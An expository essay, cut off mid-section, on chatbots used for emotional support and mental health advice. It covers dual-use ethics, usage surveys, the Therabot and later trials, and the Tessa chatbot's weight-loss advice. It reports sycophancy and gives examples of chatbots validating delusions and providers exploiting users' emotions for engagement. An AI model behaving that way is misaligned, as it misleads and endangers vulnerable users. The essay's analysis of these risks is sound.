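# Dual-Use Capabilities of AI Systems in Emotional Support and Mental Health Advice

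## What dual use means for a chatbot that gives emotional support

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text. People use chatbots to draft letters and fix computer code, and also to talk about a divorce, a panic attack or a diagnosis. Some of these personal conversations take place with therapy chatbots, which companies and universities build to deliver mental health support, usually based on an established form of therapy. Others take place on companion apps, which sell a friend, partner or character to talk to. Many more take place with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers did not originally design for emotional support, as *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) points out.

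A chatbot that gives emotional support is usually called a dual-use technology, meaning that it can do both good and harm. In a clinical trial, a therapy chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. The harm often comes from the same ability that makes these chatbots useful. For example, a manner that helps a frightened person feel understood can also make a lonely person easier to cheat.

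### From military goods to research

In its older sense, dual use describes goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that cuts turbine blades for airliners can also cut parts for missiles. Governments dealt with such goods largely through export controls and rules on who may handle dangerous materials. Later, concern extended from equipment to knowledge. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, illustrates this change with a 2004 US policy report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which identified scientific research itself as the source of danger.

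Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, give an often-quoted account of the dual-use dilemma. It arises when the same research has the potential for harm as well as good. The researcher typically intends only good, but other people may use the results to do harm. The paper's leading example is a group of Australian scientists who wanted to control plagues of mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals.

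Miller and Selgelid draw two distinctions that matter for chatbots. First, they separate whether a purpose is good or harmful from whether it is military or civilian. A drug supplier that released a pathogen to sell the cure would have a harmful civilian purpose, while some military research is purely protective. Second, they distinguish the original users of a piece of work, who apply it as its makers intended, from secondary users, who use it for another purpose.

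In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) defines a dual-use dilemma by three conditions. An agent is considering a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge; people could use that knowledge in morally desirable and morally undesirable ways; and the risk of undesirable use is high enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead. Because of the last condition, selling kitchen knives poses no dilemma, even though they have harmful uses. If we substitute a chatbot for the scientific knowledge, the agent becomes a company deciding whether to release a model that is good at comforting people, or a legislature deciding whether to allow it.

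### The abilities at issue

The five abilities that matter most here are recognising feelings, expressing empathy, remembering what a user has disclosed, persuading, and giving health information. These words describe a chatbot's output and imply nothing about whether it feels anything.

Recognising feelings means inferring mood or risk from what somebody writes. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 studies, including attempts to detect depression in social media posts, grade its severity and flag suicidal thoughts. A system that can tell despair from irritation can respond suitably to each, but anyone who wanted to exploit despair would need the same information. The ability has limits. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) collected chat histories and depression questionnaires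 from 766 volunteers, and tried to predict from language alone who had at least moderate symptoms. The best attempt scored 0.591, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

Sehgal and colleagues also name immediate replies, conversational memory and validating language among the features that make ChatGPT resemble a source of support. Memory means that a user going through a divorce doesn't have to explain it again every evening, but it also leaves a record of that person's fears and weak points. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) includes early results from an Oxford laboratory that link warm replies from Claude with more positive users. This is only a correlation, and cheerful users may draw warmer replies.

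Emotional support often requires persuasion, such as getting a frightened man to see a doctor. Many users seem ready to listen. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) summarises a survey of 2,000 UK adults, in which 38 percent trusted language models for advice on personal relationships and 67 percent trusted them for information about health. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) reports that nearly all Americans who consult chatbots about health find the information helpful. These findings don't show that the information is correct, and people who trust a source will follow its bad advice as readily as its good advice.

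### Four routes to harm

These abilities can lead to harm in at least four ways, which the following invented examples illustrate.

- Misuse against another person: a fraudster has a chatbot write tender messages to a widower for three months and then asks him for money.
- Misuse against oneself: a student with an eating disorder asks a chatbot to help her eat less than her doctor has told her to.
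- Exploitation by the provider: a company finds that users stay longer when its character sounds hurt at their leaving, and keeps the hurt tone because longer sessions sell more subscriptions.
- Failure without misuse: a man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him asks for comfort, and the chatbot replies that he is right to be afraid.

Only the fraudster and the student misuse the system in the strict sense of deliberately using it to harm someone, and the student is unusual because she is also the victim. *Responsibilities or Requirements* (Husbands, 2014) uses this sense when it describes dual-use research as beneficial work that people could misuse to cause deliberate harm. Miller and Selgelid would call both the fraudster and the student secondary users, because they use the chatbot for a purpose its maker did not intend.

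The company whose character sounds hurt is an original user. It runs its product as designed to earn revenue, and the harm to its customers is a by-product. (If it set out to make them ill, like the drug supplier with the pathogen, that would be misuse as well.) Commercial pressure in this direction exists. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that growth in personal conversations could help OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, build its advertising business. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, warned in 2025 against AI systems that exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue. Neither statement is evidence that a particular company has done this.

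In the frightened man's case nobody intends harm, which makes the failure hard to notice. The chat histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected show a less dramatic version. Participants with at least moderate depressive symptoms sought support in 11.3 percent of the conversations examined for support-seeking, compared with 5.3 percent for other participants. Yet ChatGPT directed the two groups to professional help at almost the same rate, 16.9 and 16.0 percent respectively. Someone who returns in distress month after month can seem no different from other users in any single conversation.

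Writers who say "dual use" about chatbots often mean all four routes. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, trace current crisis safeguards to "dual-use logic", by which they mean weighing a chatbot's benefits against the risk that it harms its users and the developer's liability for that harm. They cite Miller and Selgelid here, but a chatbot can harm a person in crisis by giving poor advice, without any malevolent outsider. In another field, *Consent and its discontents* applies the term to health data in UK Biobank, a large research database. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* also defines "misuse" more broadly, as any unethical or malicious application, which would include a company that exploits users but still not an honest failure.

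It seems best to use "dual use" for every case in which one ability serves both good and harmful ends, and to keep "misuse" for deliberate harm. The broad use of "dual use" has some merit because the same abilities are involved in each case, and weakening them would deprive honest users of the same comfort. But the remedies differ, which is a reason to keep a separate term for deliberate harm. A filter for bad intentions would find none in the frightened man's messages, and closing the fraudster's account would not change a company's own design.

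### How a chatbot gets its manner

A chatbot learns its manner from a very large body of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make better predictions more likely. Because the text includes novels, advice columns and support forums, the model learns the patterns people use to console one another, as well as those they use to flatter and manipulate.

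Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on selected examples to change how it behaves. An important form of fine-tuning for chatbots uses human preferences: people compare two answers to the same message and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to give answers more like those people prefer. People tend to prefer patient and sympathetic answers, and often agreeable ones too. The preference for agreeable answers is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

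Finally, the provider writes standing instructions that precede every conversation and that the user normally does not see. They may set a name, a tone of voice or topics to avoid. With different instructions, the same model can serve as a brisk assistant for accountants or an affectionate companion, without retraining.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an idea of how far fine-tuning can shift a model's manner. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships, where users push back more often and Claude has only the user's side of the story. Anthropic thinks that training for helpfulness and empathy makes it harder for the model to stay neutral under such pressure. It therefore built artificial relationship scenarios for training, had Claude write two answers to each,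 and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. When tested on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy on relationships as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic acknowledges that much else had changed between the two models, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement. The technique is also dual use, because a company that wanted more flattery could reward it in the same way.

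### How many people use chatbots for support

The best current estimate for the United States is that about one adult in ten has used a chatbot for emotional support. This figure comes from a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which also found 4 percent using chatbots for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts emotional support at 20 percent among people aged 18 to 29 and 2 percent among those aged 65 and over. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports from Pew's data that 49 percent of adults had used a chatbot at all, so roughly one chatbot user in five has used one for emotional support.

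Estimates are higher when surveys cover only AI users or ask a broader question. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. The Oxford Internet Institute's figure for regular UK users is 31 percent, but it includes asking for help with decisions. Estimates for shorter periods are lower. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an estimate that 8 percent of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes in a given week.

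Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a figure at the top of the range. In a nationally representative survey of 507 adults in December 2025, 53.6 percent used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That result deserves some suspicion because it is higher than the share of adults who, in Pew's data, had ever used a chatbot for anything.

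The figures for young people are even further apart. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, Powell (2026) interviewed the leader of a US survey of 1,727 people aged 12 to 21, which found that AI use for mental health advice rose from one in eight to almost one in five within a year. Most of these users had told no adult. In *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, Dolan (2026) reports a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, in which only 2.7 percent used chatbots for mental health support, nearly all of whom also had help from elsewhere. The American sample is older, and use rises with age. The wording probably matters too, since HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* describes the American figure as use when feeling "sad, nervous, or stressed". A fourteen-year-old who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before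 an exam fits that description but might well not think of it as mental health support.

Company logs give much smaller numbers than most surveys. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that self-expression made up a relatively small share. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic's 2025 estimate for Claude was 2.9 percent of conversations, ranging from interpersonal advice and counselling to romantic roleplay. Its 2026 figure is about 6 percent, but that counts all personal guidance, including questions about careers and money.

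Much of the gap arises because surveys count people while logs count messages or conversations. Suppose a woman sends ChatGPT 1,000 messages in a year, 20 of them seeking emotional support about her separation. If every user were like her, a survey would show that 100 percent of users seek emotional support, while the log would show that 2 percent of messages concern it, and both figures would be correct. The histories that Sehgal and colleagues analysed are consistent with this explanation. Mental health made up 5.7 percent of conversations even among participants with at least moderate depressive symptoms, and 3.1 percent among the rest.

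Some of the remaining difference comes from how the categories are defined. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classed 11 percent of usage as "expressing", which usually involves personal reflection, exploration or play. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) restricts the label to messages that seek neither information nor action, so it would exclude a widower who asks how to get through the night. Anthropic found that its analysis tool's results depended on how the researcher worded the question, and errors are hard to catch because the researchers cannot read the underlying conversations. The ChatGPT and Claude logs also leave out companion apps such as Replika, which reported more than 40 million users in 2025.

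Only 1.9 percent of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still more than 47 million a day on one company's product. United Nations University takes the 1.9 percent as evidence against the idea that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion, which is fair as a description of the typical message but doesn't account for the total volume.

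## The Therabot trial: a chatbot treats depression and anxiety

The best test of whether a chatbot makes people better is a randomised controlled trial, since usage figures cannot show this. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck. Therabot was the first generative AI therapy chatbot to go through such a trial. Generative AI composes new text, whereas most earlier therapy chatbots followed a script. A team at Dartmouth College built the app and ran the trial. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating.

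### Participants and results

The researchers advertised on Meta's platforms and enrolled 210 adults from across the United States. All had clinically significant symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app sent its users daily prompts to talk for four weeks, then left them to use it unprompted for another four. Both groups filled in standard symptom questionnaires at the start, after four weeks and after eight. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a critique of the paper, reports that only seven people withdrew or dropped out, which is very few for a trial of an app.

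The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, runs from 0 to 27, and a higher score means worse symptoms. After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and by 2.63 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, it had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points, respectively. Heinz and colleagues treat a fall of 5 points or more as clinically meaningful.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports more striking numbers: average reductions of 51 percent in depressive symptoms, 31 percent in anxiety symptoms and 19 percent in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare Therabot users with their own scores at the start. But people often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and some would have recovered anyway. Over the eight weeks, depression scores in the waiting-list group fell more than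 half as much as they did among Therabot users. The gap between the groups, about 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight, is a better estimate of what Therabot added.

Researchers usually convert such a gap into an effect size, which allows them to compare trials that used different questionnaires. The common version, Cohen's *d*, divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results scatter around the average. For depression at four weeks, the gap was 3.5 points and the standard deviation about 6.1, so *d* is roughly 0.58. If the results follow a bell curve, the average Therabot user improved more than about 72 percent of the people on the waiting list. (This is simple division, and a statistical model that uses more of the data can give a different figure.)

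The reported effect sizes at four weeks were 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 or more is considered large, but neither estimate is precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for weight concerns, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.26 (a small effect) to 1.37 (a very large one).

Participants used Therabot for six hours on average, which Dartmouth equates with about eight therapy sessions. They sent an average of 260 messages each, with a range of 1 to 1,557. They rated their therapeutic alliance with the chatbot, meaning the trust and collaboration between a patient and a therapist, about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who led the research, had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend. Clinicians consider this bond essential to successful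 therapy, so it may well be part of how Therabot works, but a fraudster would want the same bond with a victim.

### Training and crisis detection

Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began work on Therabot in 2019. Their team spent more than 100,000 hours on it, much of it on a collection of model dialogues between therapist and patient. The dialogues follow cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change the habits of thought and behaviour that prolong their distress. The team then fine-tuned a large language model on these dialogues. With each new message from a user, the app also sends the model the earlier conversation, which serves as its memory.

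In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn reports Jacobson's argument for using generative AI. If someone drinks at parties to dull social anxiety, a scripted program has to treat the drinking and the anxiety one after the other, but a language model can discuss them together, as a therapist would. Scripted programs also give everyone the same content, and most people soon stop using them.

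But nobody can check Therabot's replies in advance. Heinz told Dartmouth that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back", and called this the source of both the effectiveness and the risk. In tests of earlier versions, more than 90 percent of replies were consistent with good therapeutic practice, and up to one in ten were not. That was enough for the team to go ahead with a trial.

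The team therefore spent two of its first five years on safety, and trained a separate model to detect signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts. When the model detects one, the user sees a flashing button that can connect them directly to emergency services or a crisis line. This is a crisis referral, a response that directs a user at risk to a hotline, emergency service or professional. Therabot continues the conversation in the meantime, because Jacobson thinks cutting off someone who is already willing to engage could do serious harm. The detector sometimes raises false alarms, for instance when people mention thoughts of death but don't intend to act on them.

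### How much of the safety came from staff

A team of clinicians and researchers supervised Therabot. When the detector flagged a conversation, a staff member called or texted the participant to assess the danger and, if necessary, arrange further care. Staff also reviewed all of Therabot's replies after the app sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, for example because it gave medical advice, they contacted the participant to correct it.

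According to National Elf Service, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct Therabot. The 106 users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages. That is also about one intervention for every four users, although some users may have needed several.

The trial had no unsupervised group, so we can't tell from these numbers how safe Therabot would have been alone. The 13 corrections show that the software made mistakes its own safeguards did not stop. Staff read replies only after they were sent, so they could limit the damage from a bad reply but not stop it from reaching the user. In most of the 15 safety concerns, the button and Therabot's own response might have been enough, or a phone call might have been necessary. The trial's safety record therefore applies only to a chatbot supervised by clinicians. Supervision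 may also have contributed to the benefit, if people took the program more seriously because professionals were watching.

This matters because supervision costs much more than software. With 100,000 users and the same rates, staff would have to review the replies to 26 million messages and step in about 26,000 times. Jacobson argues for Therabot by citing the shortage of therapists, which he puts at one available provider for every 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety. A service that needs clinicians to read everything would run into the same shortage. A company could save money by checking only flagged conversations, but the trial did not test this.

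When the results came out, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without human oversight. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), he describes a correspondingly modest use, in which the chatbot guides a patient between appointments through an exercise assigned in therapy to face something frightening.

### Objections to the trial

The most serious objection is that the control group was on a waiting list. People who get an app also get attention, a daily reminder to look after themselves and a reason to expect improvement, and any of these can lower a symptom score. Everyone knew which group they were in, and participants rated their own symptoms. The trial therefore shows that Therabot with staff support was better than waiting, but not that the therapeutic content was responsible or that Therabot was better than a self-help book.

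The researchers tried to reduce the problem by planning equal contact with both groups. Jacobson also argues that the improvements match those from the best outpatient therapy. But he is comparing people in different studies, who may have differed in how ill they were and how much they wanted to try a chatbot. Only a trial that assigns similar people to Therabot or to a therapist could show whether the two work equally well.

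A second objection is that the participants volunteered after seeing an advertisement. About 60 percent had a university degree, and most were presumably willing to confide in a chatbot. Heinz and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be biased towards younger people who are comfortable with technology, but National Elf Service thinks they give too little attention to education and income. Self-selection doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups, since both were made up of volunteers, but a retired farmer whose doctor tells him to download the app might not benefit as much. National Elf Service also points out that around 27 percent of participants were receiving other treatment, which seems less worrying because random assignment should have spread them across both groups.

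The follow-up was also short, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Encouragingly, the benefit lasted to the eighth week, after the daily prompts had stopped. But participants could still use Therabot throughout, so the trial did not test whether the benefit lasts once people stop using it.

The people who invented Therabot also tested it. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Jacobson and Heinz have since founded a company to bring it into use. In July 2026, the app was still in beta testing, and further trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. A positive result from a team with no stake in the product would be more convincing than another from Dartmouth. The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with another active treatment.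 It adds that people in Therabot's eating disorder group were at risk of a disorder but did not have an established one, so the result is more about prevention than treatment.

### The trials of 2026

Randomised trials published in 2026 partly confirm the result. They tested other products, and the benefits they found were mostly smaller or less certain.

The Therabot team justified building a special chatbot partly by saying that existing companion chatbots, though engaging, lacked training and evaluation for clinical symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a special design makes a difference by comparing a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT. This makes it the most informative study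 for the question of dual use. It assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an app that helps users define a problem and find a small step towards solving it. Another talked to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. The third only filled in questionnaires.

Depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with questionnaires alone (effect size 0.47), and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (effect size 0.44). The difference between the two chatbots was close to zero. Neither significantly improved anxiety or well-being. Kuta and colleagues put the smallest important change on the depression scale at about 3.3 points. Neither ChatMind nor ChatGPT reached that threshold, but Therabot's advantage over the waiting list narrowly exceeded it.

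The two chatbots may not be equally good. The trial was small, more than a third of participants did not complete the final survey, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a moderate advantage for either chatbot. In the ChatMind group, 39 percent completed all their sessions, compared with 62 percent of the ChatGPT group, so ChatMind may have had less chance to work. Still, the result suggests that some of the benefit comes from abilities that any good chatbot has. If so, a rule that kept general-purpose chatbots away from emotional subjects would remove a source of relief as well as a risk.

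Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, even though they relied on each product's automatic safeguards. But they excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and did not require participants to have symptoms. Their trial therefore provides little evidence about how an unsupervised chatbot would respond to the people in the Therabot trial.

*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 45 university students over 30 days. Its chatbot taught mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that trains people to manage intense emotions. Here students kept to the programme more consistently with the specialised chatbot, in 71 percent of weeks, compared with 42 percent for a general-purpose chatbot and 53 percent for an ordinary website. The emotional tone of their writing also improved more than with the general-purpose chatbot. But a more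 positive tone does not show that a student has recovered, and Ye and colleagues say that their pilot does not establish clinical benefit.

ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes another trial, in which distressed university students used a conversational AI platform or attended face-to-face group therapy led by human therapists. After 12 weeks, anxiety scores were lower in the AI group. This comparison partly addresses the objection to using a waiting list, since group therapy also provides attention and hope. But group therapy is not the same as individual therapy, and students may be unusually comfortable with chatbots. The investigators, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, think such a system is best suited to early help or to use alongside other care.

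The longest of these trials found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of 400 pregnant women and new parents from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States. Half received access to a generative chatbot for maternal health, and half received monthly children's books. After a year, the groups differed by 0.23 points on the depression scale and 0.10 on an anxiety scale, and the confidence intervals rule out an average benefit much larger than one point on either.

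This chatbot gave information about pregnancy and infants and was not designed as therapy. The researchers also did not select people for depression or anxiety, so many participants may have had little room to improve. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the Therabot result, but it does show that giving people a chatbot is not in itself a treatment. People who used it more also had higher anxiety scores, perhaps because anxious people ask more questions or because the answers worried them.

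Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, also point to smaller effects than Therabot's. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog essay, describes a meta-analysis by Sohn and colleagues of 39 randomised chatbot trials. The pooled effect sizes were 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. Thirty-five of the 39 trials had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants can almost always tell whether they are talking to a chatbot. There were also signs that some disappointing depression results had not been published.

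*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled a narrower set of trials and found an effect size of 0.40 for depression across ten studies, but almost no effect for anxiety across eight. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent for depression but not for anxiety. Long-term benefit is also doubtful. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 analysis by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect on either condition three months later.

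In February 2026, Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called the evidence on the effectiveness of chatbots in general "still thin" (Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*). That still seems right for anxiety, severe illness and anything beyond a few months, but it now looks a little too pessimistic for short-term relief of mild or moderate depression.

### Where the 16 percent figure comes from

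Articles about therapy chatbots often say that only 16 percent of those based on large language models have been rigorously tested to see whether they work. SmarterArticles found the figure at the start of the preprint *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), which took it from a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua, Siddals, Torous and colleagues.

Hua and colleagues examined 160 studies of mental health chatbots published from 2020 to 2024. They sorted the studies by whether each one tested if the technology functioned, if people would use it, or if symptoms improved. Chatbots based on large language models accounted for 45 percent of new studies by 2024, and 16 percent of those studies measured whether symptoms improved. Across all types of chatbot, including older scripted ones, the share was 47 percent.

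The figure describes published studies, but people often repeat it as if it described products. The share of products with such evidence is probably lower, because many apps have never been studied. The figure is also out of date, because the review stopped at the end of 2024, three months before the Therabot results appeared. It includes neither that trial nor the trials published in 2026.

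## The Tessa chatbot: health advice that suits one user and harms another

Therabot composes new replies, so its staff could correct a mistake only after a user had seen it. An older way to keep a mental health chatbot safe is to write every reply in advance, as researchers did with Tessa, a chatbot for young women at risk of an eating disorder. In May 2023, after the vendor changed the software, Tessa gave weight-loss tips to people seeking help from an eating disorder charity. The charity withdrew it within a day of seeing the evidence.

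### A scripted programme for prevention

Tessa grew out of an online course called Student Bodies, which used cognitive behavioural methods to improve body image and reduce the desire to be thin. The course worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants, but moderators cost too much for a programme meant to reach many people. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team therefore turned the course into eight short conversations led by a chatbot, called Body Positive. The company X2AI, later known as Cass, supplied the chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson, who was also developing Therabot, was a co-author of the paper.

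Tessa followed rules to choose among prewritten replies, so it could not invent advice. But it often misinterpreted users. At one point it asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. One said it was when she was underweight, and Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence and proposed working to make her feel that way more often. The same reply would have suited someone who remembered winning a race.

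The researchers found such errors by reading transcripts. Over six months they reviewed about 52,000 user comments, which took no more than 60 hours, and replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. After the main changes, they found only a few minor errors in later comments. This kind of repair works well for a scripted chatbot because a corrected reply stays corrected for every later user.

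A randomised trial then tested the programme. It had 700 participants, all women, according to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the US charity that had funded Tessa's development, as reported in Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a paper on a similar chatbot, reports that Body Positive reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk women and showed potential for preventing eating disorders. But the programme was for women who were not yet ill. Its screening questionnaire excluded anyone who seemed to have an eating disorder, even a mild one, and the researchers referred those women to NEDA's helpline and list of treatment providers.

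### The weight-loss advice and the withdrawal

In March 2023, NEDA told its volunteers that it was closing the helpline after more than 20 years and would "begin to pivot" to automated resources, including Tessa. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said these were separate decisions and that NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could replace human contact. Even so, people with an eating disorder now had a reason to try Tessa, although its designers had screened them out.

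Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) gives the account of Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had had an eating disorder since childhood and who tried Tessa that May. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and its suggestions included resources on healthy eating. When she asked for more detail, it recommended a weekly rate of weight loss and a daily calorie limit. Maxwell said that this "might sound benign to the general listener" but that a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder.

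Other users posted similar conversations. Some said Tessa kept recommending dieting after they told it about their eating disorder, according to Patient Safety Learning's *USA*, a summary of the news coverage. NEDA took the chatbot offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. The screenshots are good evidence of what Tessa wrote, but they don't show whether it made anyone more ill.

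### Who was responsible

The parties agree that the advice was unsuitable, and both NEDA and Cass apologised. They disagree about how it got there.

Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* quotes her as saying that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the original team, said her version could not have failed in this way because the team had scripted every response to keep generative AI away from these users.

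NEDA also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. But in Maxwell's account, an ordinary question about eating disorders was enough to elicit harmful advice, so her case looks much more like a failure without misuse.

The generative feature is the most likely cause of the advice Maxwell received, but it can't explain an earlier complaint. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder organisation, said that Tessa was telling her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws said that this text was scripted, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team had not written it. Both could be right, because Chan and colleagues mention that Tessa used some of the vendor platform's ready-made functions, including one for answering questions. The text may have come from there, but nobody has confirmed this.

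NEDA therefore knew seven months before the withdrawal that Tessa could produce dieting advice. Rauws also said NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature early in 2023, but Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. Whoever is right about the contract, the trial no longer described the product, because both the software and its likely users had changed.

Some later chatbots in this field have gone back to scripts. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule-based chatbot for people awaiting eating disorder treatment. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another that is already in public use.

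### Why the same advice can help or harm

A doctor might reasonably tell an overweight man with high blood pressure to eat less, weigh himself regularly and keep a record of his meals. The same advice could push a woman with anorexia towards a medical emergency. A filter that checks only the answer cannot separate these cases, because the answer is the same in both, so the chatbot needs some information about the person asking.

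Suppose 1,000 women ask a general-purpose chatbot for a diet. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8 percent of women in Western countries have an eating disorder, so if these women are typical, about 80 have one. The true number is probably higher, since people with eating disorders are more likely to ask. Answering everyone would give dangerous advice to about 80 women, while refusing everyone would withhold ordinary health advice from the other 920.

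The choice was much easier for Tessa. A large share of the people who turn to an eating disorder charity have an eating disorder or fear that they do, and anyone else who wants a diet can find one elsewhere. Users would have lost almost nothing from a ban on all weight-loss advice, which NEDA's policy already prohibited. A crude text filter would have worked for Tessa, but only because so much about its users could be inferred from the setting.

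A general-purpose chatbot has no such setting and would have to ask. Some users will answer honestly. But fewer than 20 percent of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment, according to Chan and colleagues, so many have probably never had a diagnosis to report. Others have a reason to hide their diagnosis, like the student in the earlier example who wants to eat less than her doctor has told her to. A chatbot that remembers previous conversations might notice what she leaves out, but only if she mentioned it in one of them.

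Adding a warning to the answer is a simpler remedy, and it works for some kinds of advice. A parent who reads that young babies must not drink water will normally follow the warning, because they want the baby to be well. A warning is less likely to work when the user's illness makes the harmful part of the advice attractive. Tessa warned against rapid weight loss and suggested professional advice, as Becker's Behavioral Health notes, but its answer still included a calorie limit that users could follow.

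### How often chatbots give unsafe medical answers

The same problem occurs throughout medicine. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions to four chatbots and had physicians judge the 888 answers. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, and were like those people type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby's fever or get rid of a headache. The researchers entered each question on the chatbot's public website without background. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2026, but nearly all the answers date from late 2024.

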